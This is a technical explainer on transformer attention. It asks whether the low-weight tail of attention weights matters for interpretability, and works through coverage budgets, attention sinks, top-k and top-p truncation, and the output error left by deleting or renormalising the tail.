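# Does low-weight attention matter? Top-k and sparse attention as tests

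## Attention weights, their tail, and why explanations leave it out

Attention moves information between positions in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Every layer has several attention heads. For each token, a head computes a weighted average over that token and all earlier ones, and the model adds the result to the token's vector. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Usually a few are large and many are small.

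People who explain what an attention head does usually mention only its large attention weights. Whether leaving out the small ones is justified is an open question in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.

### One head, step by step

A head starts from three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It gets each of them by multiplying the token's current vector by a matrix learned in training. The query belongs to the token that receives information, and the keys belong to the tokens it may receive from. To score a pair, the head takes the dot product of query and key (multiply matching entries, add up the results) and divides by the square root of the number of entries. The softmax function turns the scores s into attention weights α, and the output z is the average of the value vectors v under those weights:

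αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

z = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Suppose the head is computing its output for "and" in the four tokens "Mary went home and", and the query for "and" is (1, 1, 1, 1). The numbers are invented.

| Token | Key | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (2, 2, 1, 1) | 6/2 = 3 | 20.09 | 0.757 | (4, 0) |
| went | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2/2 = 1 | 2.72 | 0.102 | (0, 4) |
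| home | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2/2 = 1 | 2.72 | 0.102 | (0, −4) |
| and | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0/2 = 0 | 1.00 | 0.038 | (0, 0) |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, 26.52, gives the weights. The output is (3.03, 0), about three quarters of the value vector of "Mary"; the contributions of "went" and "home" cancel. If we keep only the token with the largest weight, the other three tokens form the tail. The tail mass, the sum of their weights, is 0.243. The coverage of the kept set, its share of the total weight, is 0.757.

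The formula gives every visible token a weight above zero, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. If "and" had scored −10 instead of 0, it would still have received about two millionths of the weight. Every head therefore has a tail for every query, however sharply it concentrates on one token, although computers may round very small weights to zero.

Long texts make this worse. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that, if the scores stay within fixed bounds, softmax must spread its weight more thinly as the number of tokens n grows. If the highest and lowest scores differ by δ, no weight can exceed exp(δ)/n. With δ = 10 and a million tokens, the largest possible weight is 0.022. With δ = 20, the bound rules nothing out until the text passes about 480 million tokens, so the theorem alone does not show how diffuse a real head is. *Long-Context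 Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) points out that added tokens with low scores always take some weight under softmax, whereas a replacement function called α-entmax can give them exactly zero. Because softmax always produces a tail, the tail's existence is not evidence that the model uses it.

### A head that copies and a head that averages

Explanations in this field are often circuits, small sets of model components and connections proposed to explain a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph, with components or features as the nodes and the flow of information between them as the edges.

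*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes such a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". The circuit has 26 heads. Its name mover heads produce the answer by attending to (giving a large weight to) "Mary" from the last position and copying the name to the output. There is good evidence that they copy. When the researchers simulated perfect attention to a name, these heads put that name among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

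But the average weight on the right name was 0.59. The other 0.41 went to other tokens, perhaps in part to an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives much weight regardless of the text. The explanation "It copies the name" leaves out this remaining weight. The usual check on a circuit would not expose the omission, because Wang and colleagues switched off the components outside the circuit, while a name mover head inside it kept all its attention weights. A good score on that check supports the list of heads in the circuit more than it supports the description of what each head does.

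Induction heads can be described in the same kind of sentence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes them as searching for an earlier occurrence of the current token, attending to the token that came next, and raising that token's probability.

Other heads have diffuse attention, with weight spread thinly over many tokens. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied six of these heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Their weight falls off slowly over hundreds of preceding tokens and depends only weakly on what those tokens are. Together the six heads produce something close to a running summary of the preceding text's vocabulary, to which each token adds a small amount. One neuron in the same layer takes its input from this summary and activates on Commonwealth rather than American English. Words such as "favour", "centre" and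 "BBC" raise its input, while "favor", "center" and "Texas" lower it. Gibson compared the contribution this account predicts for such neurons with the true contribution on 1,000 random web texts and found a median correlation of 0.95.

A list of the top five tokens would not describe these heads, because their signal is the sum of many small terms. They are unusual even in their own layer, where most heads put the majority of their weight on the previous 50 tokens. The correlation concerns what the heads pass on to the neurons, not how much the model's predictions depend on it.

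Explanations are biased towards large weights because a sentence can name one source token but not four hundred. The tools have the same bias. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a program from the AI company Anthropic for inspecting heads. The program colours each token by the largest weight in its row, and its summary plots use the token pairs with the largest outputs. The researchers have so far studied one pair of tokens at a time, and they point out that they would miss any logic that depends on competition among keys. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the score of a single pair into contributions from interpretable features. The researchers acknowledge that this does not directly explain the weights, because softmax sets each score against the scores at all other positions. Luger and colleagues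 would also like to find a feature hidden in the low activations of many heads, each of which looks interpretable from its high activations, but they know of no confirmed case in a real language model.

The tail of a diffuse head may carry computation that an explanation must capture, or it may exist only because softmax cannot return zero. Gibson's heads suggest that it carries computation. *Make Each Token Count* (2026), by contrast, starts from the idea that irrelevant tokens in a long text dilute the attention on useful evidence. Its method learns which tokens to discard, and it matched or beat the model that kept every token on a range of long-context tasks. This is decent evidence that some attention weight is wasted, but the method selects tokens by their predicted usefulness, so the result does not show that the wasted weight is on low-weight tokens in particular.

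### Why efficiency research supplies evidence

Much of the relevant evidence comes from engineers whose aim was to save memory and time. A model that generates text needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step. It stores them instead of recomputing them, and this store is the KV cache. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size in bytes as

2 × layers × key-value heads per layer × entries per vector × tokens × bytes per number.

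For Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the key-value cache takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore takes 42 GB, over half the memory of an 80 GB Nvidia H100 chip, and the model reads all of it for every token it generates. For the smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B, *MosaicKV* (2026) reports that attention takes 84.7% of the time needed to generate each token with 128,000 tokens of context, and 97.9% with a million, a length that frontier models now accept.

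Engineers therefore drop tokens. Some methods evict tokens, removing them from the cache permanently so that no later query can read them. Others keep the whole cache but read only part of it for each query, which saves time but no memory. *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 150 papers with "sparse attention" in the title between January 2025 and January 2026. It also compared six methods on nine tasks, using models of 4 to 72 billion parameters and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and skipping up to 95% of the query-key pairs.

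Each of these methods can be treated as an ablation, which removes part of a model to see what changes. Interpretability researchers also ablate whole attention heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that set the output of all induction heads to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, did little harm, which indicates that the drop did not come merely from losing that many heads.

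An experimenter running an ablation must also decide what to put in place of the part removed. Wang and colleagues found that setting a component's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on its average value, so they used that average instead. Removing the tail of a head's attention weights requires a similar choice. The experimenter can drop the weight, redistribute it to the kept tokens, or replace the tail with a summary.

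Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) test the tail most directly, in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*. They keep only the tokens with the largest weights, for every query in every head and layer, without retraining, and compare the damage with that from keeping random tokens. Methods built for speed test the tail less directly. Many select whole blocks or pages of neighbouring tokens, because chips handle those faster, so they keep some low-weight tokens and lose some high-weight ones. A drop in accuracy may therefore come from the selector, the rule that decides which tokens stay, rather than from losing the tail. If accuracy holds, it is easier to conclude that the tail was unnecessary, but only for the tasks tested.

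### Four claims under one phrase

"The tail does not matter" can mean several things. Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, argue that having few large weights, covering most of the weight, preserving a head's output and preserving performance on a task are four separate properties, none of which guarantees the next. With retraining added, the claims to test are these:

1. The tail is small. If the tail mass is close to zero, removing the tail can hardly change the head's output, unless the omitted value vectors are unusually long. An explanation could then skip it for the heads and texts in question. In the four-token example the claim is false, since the tail holds almost a quarter of the weight.

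2. The tail is large but does not affect the head's output. This is true of the example. Set the three tail weights to zero, leave the weight of "Mary" alone, and the output is still (3.03, 0), because the omitted values cancel. But change the value of "home" to (0, 4), with every weight as before, and the full output becomes (3.03, 0.82); removing the tail now wipes out the second entry. A table of attention weights looks identical in both cases, so nobody can settle this claim by looking at weights alone.

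3. The tail affects the output but not the task. Later layers may ignore the change, or the task may not need the missing information. Other parts may also compensate: when Wang and colleagues switched off the name mover heads, backup heads that do not normally copy the name took over the job. A correct answer after an ablation is therefore compatible with the tail having done real work before it. At most, an explanation of that one task may leave the tail out.

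4. A retrained model can do without it. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained existing models further under a penalty on attention connections. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 0.44%, and the loss of both stayed within about 0.05 of the original. In a toy model for two-digit addition, the ordinary version spread information over all token positions, while a version trained with the penalty got its sums right with far fewer connections. This is evidence about what a transformer can learn to do. The original model may still compute its answers through its tail, and an explanation of the retrained one need not be true of it.

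Testing the claims takes six steps. The first is to measure how much weight lies in the tail across heads, texts and context lengths. The second is to remove the tail from a trained model and record how the heads' outputs and the predictions change. The third is to choose both tasks that need one fact from the text and tasks that combine many. The fourth is to replace the tail with a summary, to find out whether the individual tokens matter or only their sum. The fifth is to retrain the model without a tail and see whether the damage persists once the other parts have adapted. The sixth is to interpret the results for each head and task as evidence for or against leaving the tail out of an explanation.

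## Measuring how much weight lies outside the largest entries

Researchers call a head's attention sparse in two senses, and a head can be sparse in one but not the other. The first is a count of the tokens whose weight is above some threshold. The second is a coverage budget, which is the number of tokens, taken from the largest weight downwards, needed to reach a given coverage. Only the budget reflects the tail mass, because the count ignores all weights below its threshold, however much they add up to.

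### A small count beside a large budget

Suppose a query has 100,000 visible tokens, with scores drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 12 tokens then have more than 24 times the average weight. Together they hold less than 0.4% of the total weight, even though they would stand out on a plot where the other weights look flat. Covering 90% of the weight takes about 61,000 tokens, counting from the largest weight down.

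Yang and Li prove both halves of this contrast. With a suitably chosen threshold, the count grows only like the natural logarithm of the number of tokens n. The budget K for a tail mass of η, by contrast, approaches a fixed share of all tokens:

K/n → Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − η) − σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For 90% coverage, η is 0.1 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With σ = 1, subtracting σ leaves 0.28, and Φ(0.28) = 0.61.

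The formula follows because softmax weights each token by the exponential of its score, which shifts the centre of a normal distribution of scores from 0 to σ² without changing its width. With σ = 1, most of the weight therefore belongs to the many tokens with scores around 1, and very little to the few near the maximum, which is a little above 4. Collecting 90% of the weight means keeping every token that scores above the 10th percentile of the shifted distribution, which is 1 − 1.28 = −0.28. In the original distribution, 61% of tokens score higher than that.

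The budget shrinks quickly as the spread of scores grows. The same formula gives 24% of tokens for σ = 2 and 4.3% for σ = 3. Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025) derive the same rule in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* and check it by simulation with 10,000 tokens. For 99% coverage at σ = 1, the formula and the simulated average both give 9,077 tokens. At σ = 3, the formula gives 2,503 and the simulation 2,585. Scores in trained models are neither independent nor exactly normal, so the 61% illustrates how many tokens may be needed but does not predict the number for any real head.

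### The slope test

A second result from Yang and Li needs no assumption about how the scores arise. If G(j) is the gap between the highest score and the jth-highest, the weight at rank j is exp(−G(j)) times the largest weight. When the gap grows as γ log j, that factor is 1/j^γ, so the total weight is the largest weight times 1 + 1/2^γ + 1/3^γ + …. This sum stays bounded as the text gets longer only if γ is above 1. So if the ranked scores fall faster than the logarithm of the rank, a fixed number of tokens reaches the target coverage at any length. If they fall more slowly, the number of tokens must grow with the text.

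More exactly, if G(j) ≥ γ log j − b at every rank, with γ > 1 and b ≥ 0, the budget is at most

K ≤ (eᵇ / ((γ − 1)η))^(1/(γ − 1)), rounded up.

With b = 0 and 90% coverage, the bound is 10 tokens for a slope of 2, 400 for a slope of 1.5, and more than 300 million for a slope of 1.2. A budget that does not depend on length can therefore still be too large to be useful for a text of a million tokens. On the other side of the boundary, if the weights fall exactly as 1/√j (a slope of 0.5), 90% coverage takes about 81% of the tokens in any long text.

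The condition is hard to apply because it has to hold at every rank, and a slope fitted to the first 4,000 ranks describes only those ranks. Yang and Li fitted the profile of ranked scores at 4,000 tokens (4K) and used it, without refitting, to predict the 90%-style coverage budgets at 128K. The predictions were off by more than a factor of 1.5, which they had set in advance as the largest acceptable error. At a fixed length, the fit beat a shuffled control on five of six models. But the largest weight changed with length, and with it the concentration of the whole distribution, so claims about coverage in long texts need measurements at those lengths.

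### What trained models look like

Nearly every head is sparse when measured by the number of tokens with large weights. Yang and Li counted the tokens whose weight exceeds a tenth of the largest weight for the same query, in five language models and at context lengths from 4K to 128K. Heads dominated by a sink or by a few other tokens typically had 1 to 7 such tokens. In Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, which have many heads with broad attention, the count was 12 to 19 at the longest contexts. In at least 96% of the heads tested in each model, the count grew more slowly than the context length.

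The results for coverage are more mixed. *MAGICPIG* (Chen, Sadhukhan and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to dispute the common belief that attention is always sparse. It reported layers in which the top 20% of tokens held only 70 to 80% of the weight, so dropping the other tokens would remove 20 to 30% of it.

The budget can also change enormously from one query to the next, so an average may not describe individual queries well. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two examples from retrieval heads, the minority of heads that fetch related content from far back in a text. For the query token "Galápagos" in a long passage, covering 90% of the weight took about 8,000 tokens, and the top 4,000 covered only about 75%. For a query in a needle test, which hides one fact in a long irrelevant text and then asks for it, two tokens held 96.6% of the weight.

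Tzachristas and colleagues measured budgets on BERT, an older model whose heads read the text in both directions. They asked for 99% coverage, and also recorded what a fixed allowance of 16 tokens would lose:

| Text length | Tokens for 99% coverage (mean) | Share of the text | Tail mass with 16 tokens kept (mean) | Tail mass with 16 tokens kept (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 59.6 | 47% | 0.160 | 0.568 |
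| 256 | 108.2 | 42% | 0.208 | 0.700 |
| 512 | 206.2 | 40% | 0.263 | 0.797 |

The number of tokens needed grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. It is large partly because the coverage target is strict. At 512 tokens, lowering the target to 95% reduced the number needed from 206 to 124. Heads also differ greatly. On short paragraphs of about 15 tokens, one first-layer head needed practically every token for 99% coverage, while a head two layers later needed an average of 1.14. These texts are very short by current standards, so the table is better evidence of variation between heads than of the share of tokens needed at 128K.

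Training concentrates attention. When Yang and Li trained two small models from scratch on real text, about 93% of heads in one and 75% in the other came to place 90% of their attention weight on a tenth of the tokens or fewer. Some heads also reached this level when the models were trained on random bytes, but fewer did. This means that attention becomes concentrated partly because the model learns from language, but a head with concentrated attention has not necessarily learned anything useful.

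### Attention sinks distort both measures

In many heads, an attention sink takes most of the weight but adds little to the output. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models.

The usual explanation starts from the fact that softmax weights must sum to one, even when a head has nothing to contribute. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax models need an attention sink to solve a simple task. The model must output the average of the tokens so far at one marked position and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that does this with vanishing error must put almost all its weight on the first token at every unmarked position. For deeper models, the theorem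 guarantees a sink in at least one layer and at one position. ReLU attention, which turns negative scores into exact zeros and does not force the weights to sum to one, can solve the task with no weight on the first token. Some real heads behave much like the model in the proof, including one in Gemma 7B, cited by Ran-Milo, that becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

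A sink that switches a head off needs a short value vector, since a long one would be added to the output at every such position. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, put a bound on its length. Suppose the sink gets at least 1 − ε of the weight, the head's output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V. Then the sink's value vector has length at most

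(δ + εV) / (1 − ε).

The tokens other than the sink share at most ε of the weight, which is too little to cancel the sink's value vector if it is long. For example, if the sink has a weight of 0.90 and the output is zero, the sink's value vector can be at most a ninth as long as the longest of the others.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found much shorter keys and values at the first token than elsewhere, and *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) described the same pattern as "value-state drains". In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) compared five models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. In each model, the median length of the sink's value vector was between 0.05 and 0.30 times that of a typical value in the same head. At a ratio of 0.1, a sink with weight 0.90 adds a vector only as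 long as an ordinary token would add with weight 0.09. This contribution is small but not zero, and the sink's value tends to point slightly away from the others.

In vision transformers, which process images, Fesser and colleagues also found sinks with value vectors of ordinary length, mostly in deeper layers. These sinks add much the same vector at many positions, so they do affect the output. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models, where a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output. Checking the length of a sink's value vector therefore helps show whether the sink can be set aside.

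Ordinary sinks make attention look more concentrated than it is. Chen and colleagues left the sink out and found the remaining weight spread much more evenly. In an invented example, a sink has weight 0.90, ten other tokens share 0.02 equally, and 8,000 others share the last 0.08 equally. Keeping the sink and the ten tokens retains 92% of the total weight but only 20% of the weight outside the sink.

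| Measure | Sink included | Sink left out |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens above a tenth of the largest weight | 1 | 10 |
| Coverage of the kept tokens | 92% | 20% |
| Tokens needed for 90% coverage | 1 | 7,010 |

The 92% is correct, but nearly all of it is the sink's weight of 0.90. The other tokens receive 0.10, of which the kept set includes 0.02. If a kept set has coverage C and includes a sink of weight a, it covers (C − a)/(1 − a) of the non-sink weight, here 0.02/0.10, or one fifth. Describing the head as attending only to the ten kept tokens would therefore leave out four fifths of its attention to non-sink tokens.

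The sink-free figure can mislead too. If the sink had weight 0.999, attention over the other tokens might look just as diffuse, with those tokens together receiving only 0.001 of the weight. Such a head may be doing nothing for that query. Both figures are needed, along with the sink weight that connects them.

To find the sinks to leave out, a common rule described by Su and colleagues adds up the weight each token receives from all queries and flags any token whose total is far above the average, for example 1,000 times the average. But each query's weights sum to one, so the average total is exactly one, and no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can exceed that threshold. Short texts therefore need a lower one. Removing only the first token may also miss some sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found that in some models, mostly larger ones,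 other tokens become sinks partway through the layers. In DeepSeek-14B, these tokens' keys and values look ordinary before layer 22 and afterwards resemble those of the first token. The paper counts a token as a sink if the cosine similarity between its vector and the first token's in the same layer is above 0.95.

### Fixed k or fixed coverage

An experiment that removes low-weight tokens needs a rule for how many tokens to keep. Top-k truncation keeps the k tokens with the largest weights for every query and head. Top-p selection instead keeps the smallest set of tokens whose weights sum to at least p. In *Twilight*, Lin, Tang and colleagues took this idea from text generation, where a model may draw its next word from the smallest set of candidates whose probabilities sum to at least a given total.

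In one head from their paper, 16 tokens gave a coverage of 0.67, 97 gave 0.80 and 1,024 gave 0.87. Going from 97 tokens to 1,024 therefore bought only 0.07. Zhou and colleagues report a similar trade-off for retrieval heads with 35,483 tokens available:

| Rule | Tokens kept | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| k = 2,048 | 2,048 | 64.2% |
| k = 4,096 | 4,096 | 77.6% |
| k = 16,384 | 16,384 | 93.8% |
| p = 0.9 | 8,504 | 90.0% |

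Fixed coverage is the cleaner way to test whether low-weight tokens matter, because every query loses about the same amount of weight. With a fixed k, a focused query may lose almost nothing while a diffuse one loses a third of its weight, so a drop in accuracy could come entirely from the diffuse queries. *QASparse* (2026) shows that the number of tokens needed for the same coverage rises overall with the query's position in the text, with local ups and downs, so a fixed k also tends to remove more weight from later queries. But k = 5 is the right test of whether an explanation may name just five tokens, because the explanation also has a fixed length.

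Top-p works poorly when a sink holds most of the weight. In the invented case above, p = 0.9 keeps only the sink. For a test of the tail, it is safer to always keep the sink and apply the target to the remaining weight.

The nominal p can also differ from the coverage a method achieves. To save time, Twilight first uses an existing method to choose a generous set of candidates, then computes softmax over only those candidates, using keys compressed to 4 bits per number. With p set to 90%, it therefore aims to keep 90% of the candidates' weight, which is about 72% of the total if the candidates hold 80%. The compression matters because top-p depends on the sizes of the weights, while top-k depends only on their order. When Lin and colleagues used 2 bits instead of 4, the captured weight fell sharply. An interpretability experiment doesn't require these shortcuts and can use an oracle selector,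 which works from the exact attention weights.

In many current models, several heads share one set of keys and values, and fast methods select tokens for the whole group at once. *Jet-QSparse* (2026) points out that selecting a fixed number of tokens then doesn't limit any single head's tail mass, because blocks of tokens that other heads prefer can fill the selection. Its method instead limits tail mass for each head, but the limits it evaluated were 0.60 and 0.40, and a cap on the number of blocks could override them. A method can therefore control tail mass explicitly and still discard about half of the weight.

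### What to record for each head and query

The basic record for one head and one query is short:

- the number of visible tokens and the weight on each sink;
- the coverage of the kept set, with and without the sinks;
- the number of tokens needed for several coverage targets, such as 80%, 90% and 99%, again with and without the sinks;
- the lengths of the value vectors, which coverage does not reflect.

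Averages over queries can hide the cases that matter most. Tzachristas and colleagues aimed for a tail mass of at most 0.01 on the short paragraphs. Keeping about 13 tokens gave a mean of 0.008, but the 95th percentile was 0.030, three times the limit. Reporting a median and a high percentile for each head would reveal such cases.

Pooling heads causes a similar problem, because the mix of head types differs between models. Yang and Li found that sink-dominated heads are common in the Llama models and broad heads are common in Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, so they sorted heads by type before averaging. Texts should also be separated by type, because the same head can have a budget of two tokens on a needle prompt and 8,000 on an ordinary passage.

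## What dropping the tail does to a head's output

Dropping the tail changes a head's output by an amount that depends on the tail mass, the value vectors of the removed tokens, and what the experimenter does with the remaining weights. Two short formulas give the exact change for a single head and query.

### The two formulas

Let t be the tail mass. Let m_S be the average value vector of the kept tokens, weighted by attention, and m_T the same average for the tail. Within each group the weights are rescaled to sum to one. The kept tokens then contribute (1 − t)m_S to the output z, and the tail contributes the rest:

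z = (1 − t)m_S + t m_T

Deletion leaves only the first term, so the change is the second:

deletion error = t m_T

Renormalisation divides every kept weight by 1 − t, which turns the output into m_S. Subtracting that from z gives

renormalisation error = (1 − t)m_S + t m_T − m_S = t(m_T − m_S)

Mudarisov and colleagues compare deleting the tail with deleting it and renormalising the remaining weights. Deletion alone removes whatever the tail contributed to the head's output. Renormalising shifts the tail's weight to the kept tokens, so the error depends on how far their average value vector is from the tail's.

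In the four-token example with "Mary", deletion changes nothing, but renormalisation moves the output from (3.03, 0) to (4, 0).

An example with one-dimensional values shows the range of outcomes. Take t = 0.4 and m_S = 1, and vary only the tail average:

| m_T | Full output | Output after deletion | Size of error | Output after renormalisation | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
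| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Every row has the same attention weights, yet removing 40% of the weight can leave the output unchanged or make it five times too large. When m_T is 1 or 0, the removal changes the output under one convention but not the other. Anyone who claims that a head "does not need its tail" therefore has to say which convention they used.

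Renormalisation gives the smaller error when the tail average m_T is closer to m_S than to zero. In one dimension with m_S = 1, that means m_T is above 0.5. In higher dimensions, the projection of m_T onto the direction of m_S must be more than half the length of m_S.

### When the tail only adds length

Adding the same vector b to every value vector changes the deletion error by tb but leaves the renormalisation error unchanged. Deletion can therefore damage the head's output just by removing part of a component that all the value vectors share.

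Mudarisov and colleagues construct an extreme case in which every value vector is identical. If the weights are also equal and a later component needs the output vector to keep 66% of its length, deletion must keep 660 of 1,000 tokens, or 6,600 of 10,000, while renormalisation needs only one token in either case. So when a model needs many tokens under deletion, those tokens may all carry the same information.

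In trained models, the tail sum does not seem to be mostly a constant shared across documents. Yang and Li kept 64 tokens at a context length of 4K in five models and added various vectors in place of the missing tail. Adding the true tail sum restored each output exactly, as the algebra requires. Adding a tail sum from another document, which should have helped if the tail were mostly constant, made the error about 1.44 times as large as adding nothing. A random vector of the right length made it about 1.41 times as large, which is what a vector at right angles to the true sum would give. These are averages, so some individual heads may still have a nearly constant tail.

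### What tail mass can guarantee

Total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Tzachristas and colleagues prove that the distance between a head's original weights and its renormalised weights is exactly the tail mass, t. The tail weights fall by a total of t, and the kept weights rise by the same total because both distributions sum to one. The absolute differences therefore sum to 2t, and half of that is t.

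They also show that another common measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the renormalised weights from the original ones, equals −log(1 − t). Both measures therefore depend only on the tail mass, not on the values. All three rows of the table above have a total variation distance of 0.4.

To turn tail mass into a limit on the error, we need a limit on the values. If no value vector is longer than V, neither average can be longer than V, which gives

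deletion error ≤ tV

renormalisation error ≤ 2tV

With V = 1, the row with m_T = −1 reaches both limits. Tzachristas and colleagues tighten the limit for renormalisation by replacing 2V with the largest distance between any kept value vector and any tail value vector. Another limit is the spread of the value vectors around the output times √(t/(1 − t)). At t = 0.01 the square root is about 0.1, so this limit is tighter than 2tV only if the spread is less than a fifth of V.

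These limits support the first of the four claims, that a small enough tail cannot matter much. But they are relative to the length of the longest value vector, and the output may be far shorter. If a sink with a value vector of zero takes 0.90 of the weight, the output is at most 0.10V long, and deleting a tail mass of only 0.01 can change it by a tenth or more.

*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that tokens with low attention weights in GPT-2 can have much longer value vectors than others. In its example, a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

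Li, Li and Lan (2026), in *MomentKV*, measured how much dropping a small tail can change the attention output in a trained model. They gave Llama-3-8B texts of 4,096 tokens and kept 128 tokens from each with H2O, which favours tokens with a large total weight from the queries so far. The tail mass averaged less than 0.08, yet the output error after renormalisation averaged more than 20% and exceeded 60% in some of the earliest layers. Even with 1,024 tokens kept, the error in the early layers exceeded 10%.

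Li and colleagues explain this by the directions of the kept average and the tail average, which were almost at right angles in every layer. Direction can't be the whole explanation, because two averages of equal length at right angles, with a tail mass of 0.08, give an error of only about 12%. To reach 20%, the tail average would have to be about twice as long as the kept one. A kept sink with a short value vector could produce that difference. This calculation is rough because it treats an average over many heads as if it were one head.

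When the kept and dropped parts of a head's output are at right angles, renormalisation always gives a larger error than deletion, because it adds a vector perpendicular to the missing one. Yet renormalising often lets a model preserve its predictions with fewer tokens, as the next section describes. The size of the error at a head is evidently a poor guide to which convention harms the predictions less.

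### Cancellation among tail tokens

Many small tail contributions can add up to a large vector or nearly cancel, depending on the directions of their value vectors. Suppose 400 tail tokens each have a weight of 0.001 and a value vector of length 1, for a tail mass of 0.4. If all the vectors point the same way, the deletion error is 0.4. If they point in random directions, it is typically about 0.02. If they come in opposite pairs, it is zero.

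Mudarisov and colleagues use a ratio that separates these cases. With yᵢ = αᵢvᵢ as the contribution of tail token i, it is

C = |Σyᵢ|² / Σ|yᵢ|²

In the example, C is 400 for aligned vectors, around 1 for random directions and 0 for opposite pairs. The paper also proves that if every value vector reaches at least a distance a in some common direction, and none is longer than V, the deletion error lies between a·t and V·t. This condition rules out cancellation, so tail mass is a good guide to the deletion error for such a head.

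If the tail's weighted value vectors sum to zero, deleting the tail without renormalising the remaining weights leaves the head's output unchanged. Renormalising them multiplies the output by 1/(1 − t), where t is the tail's total attention weight.

Cancellation can also make the error grow when more tokens are kept. If we keep both "Mary" and "went" in the four-token example, deleting the other two tokens changes the output from (3.03, 0) to (3.03, 0.41), because "home" no longer cancels "went". Testing only one value of k could produce either case, so the test should cover several. Another query gives the same tokens different weights, so values that cancel for one query may not cancel for the next.

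### Ranking tokens by their effect

Top-k truncation gives the highest coverage for any k, but the tokens with the largest weights are not always the ones whose removal would change the output most. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) compared the weights with the sizes of the projected values on Mistral-7B and found that they shared a few peaks but otherwise followed different patterns across tokens. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) had already proposed analysing attention by the length of each token's weighted vector instead of its weight alone.

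For deletion, the effect of removing one token is simply its weight times the length of its value vector. For renormalisation, we can put a single token j into the formula as the whole tail. Its tail mass is αⱼ, its tail average is vⱼ, and the kept average is (z − αⱼvⱼ)/(1 − αⱼ). The size of the error becomes

αⱼ/(1 − αⱼ) × |vⱼ − z|

Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, use this quantity to decide which token to evict. A token is cheap to remove if its value is close to the head's output, however long its value vector is. In the following invented example, the full output is 2:

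| Token | Weight | Value | Change if deleted | Change if removed with renormalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Ranking by weight removes D first. Removing C changes the head's output least if the remaining weights are left as they are, while removing B changes it least if they are renormalised. A value-aware ranking therefore has to account for whether the experiment renormalises the weights.

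Results from Mudarisov and colleagues fit this. They renormalised the kept weights and looked for the smallest k that kept the loss within 5% of the original. For Qwen-2.5-7B, k was 15 when they ranked tokens by weight and 24 when they ranked them by weight times value length. The corresponding values were 7 and 11 for Gemma-7B, and 8 and 14 for Mistral-7B. Under deletion, where weight times value length is the appropriate measure for a single token, the two rankings performed about equally on most models, and ranking by weight times value length clearly helped only Llama-2-7B.

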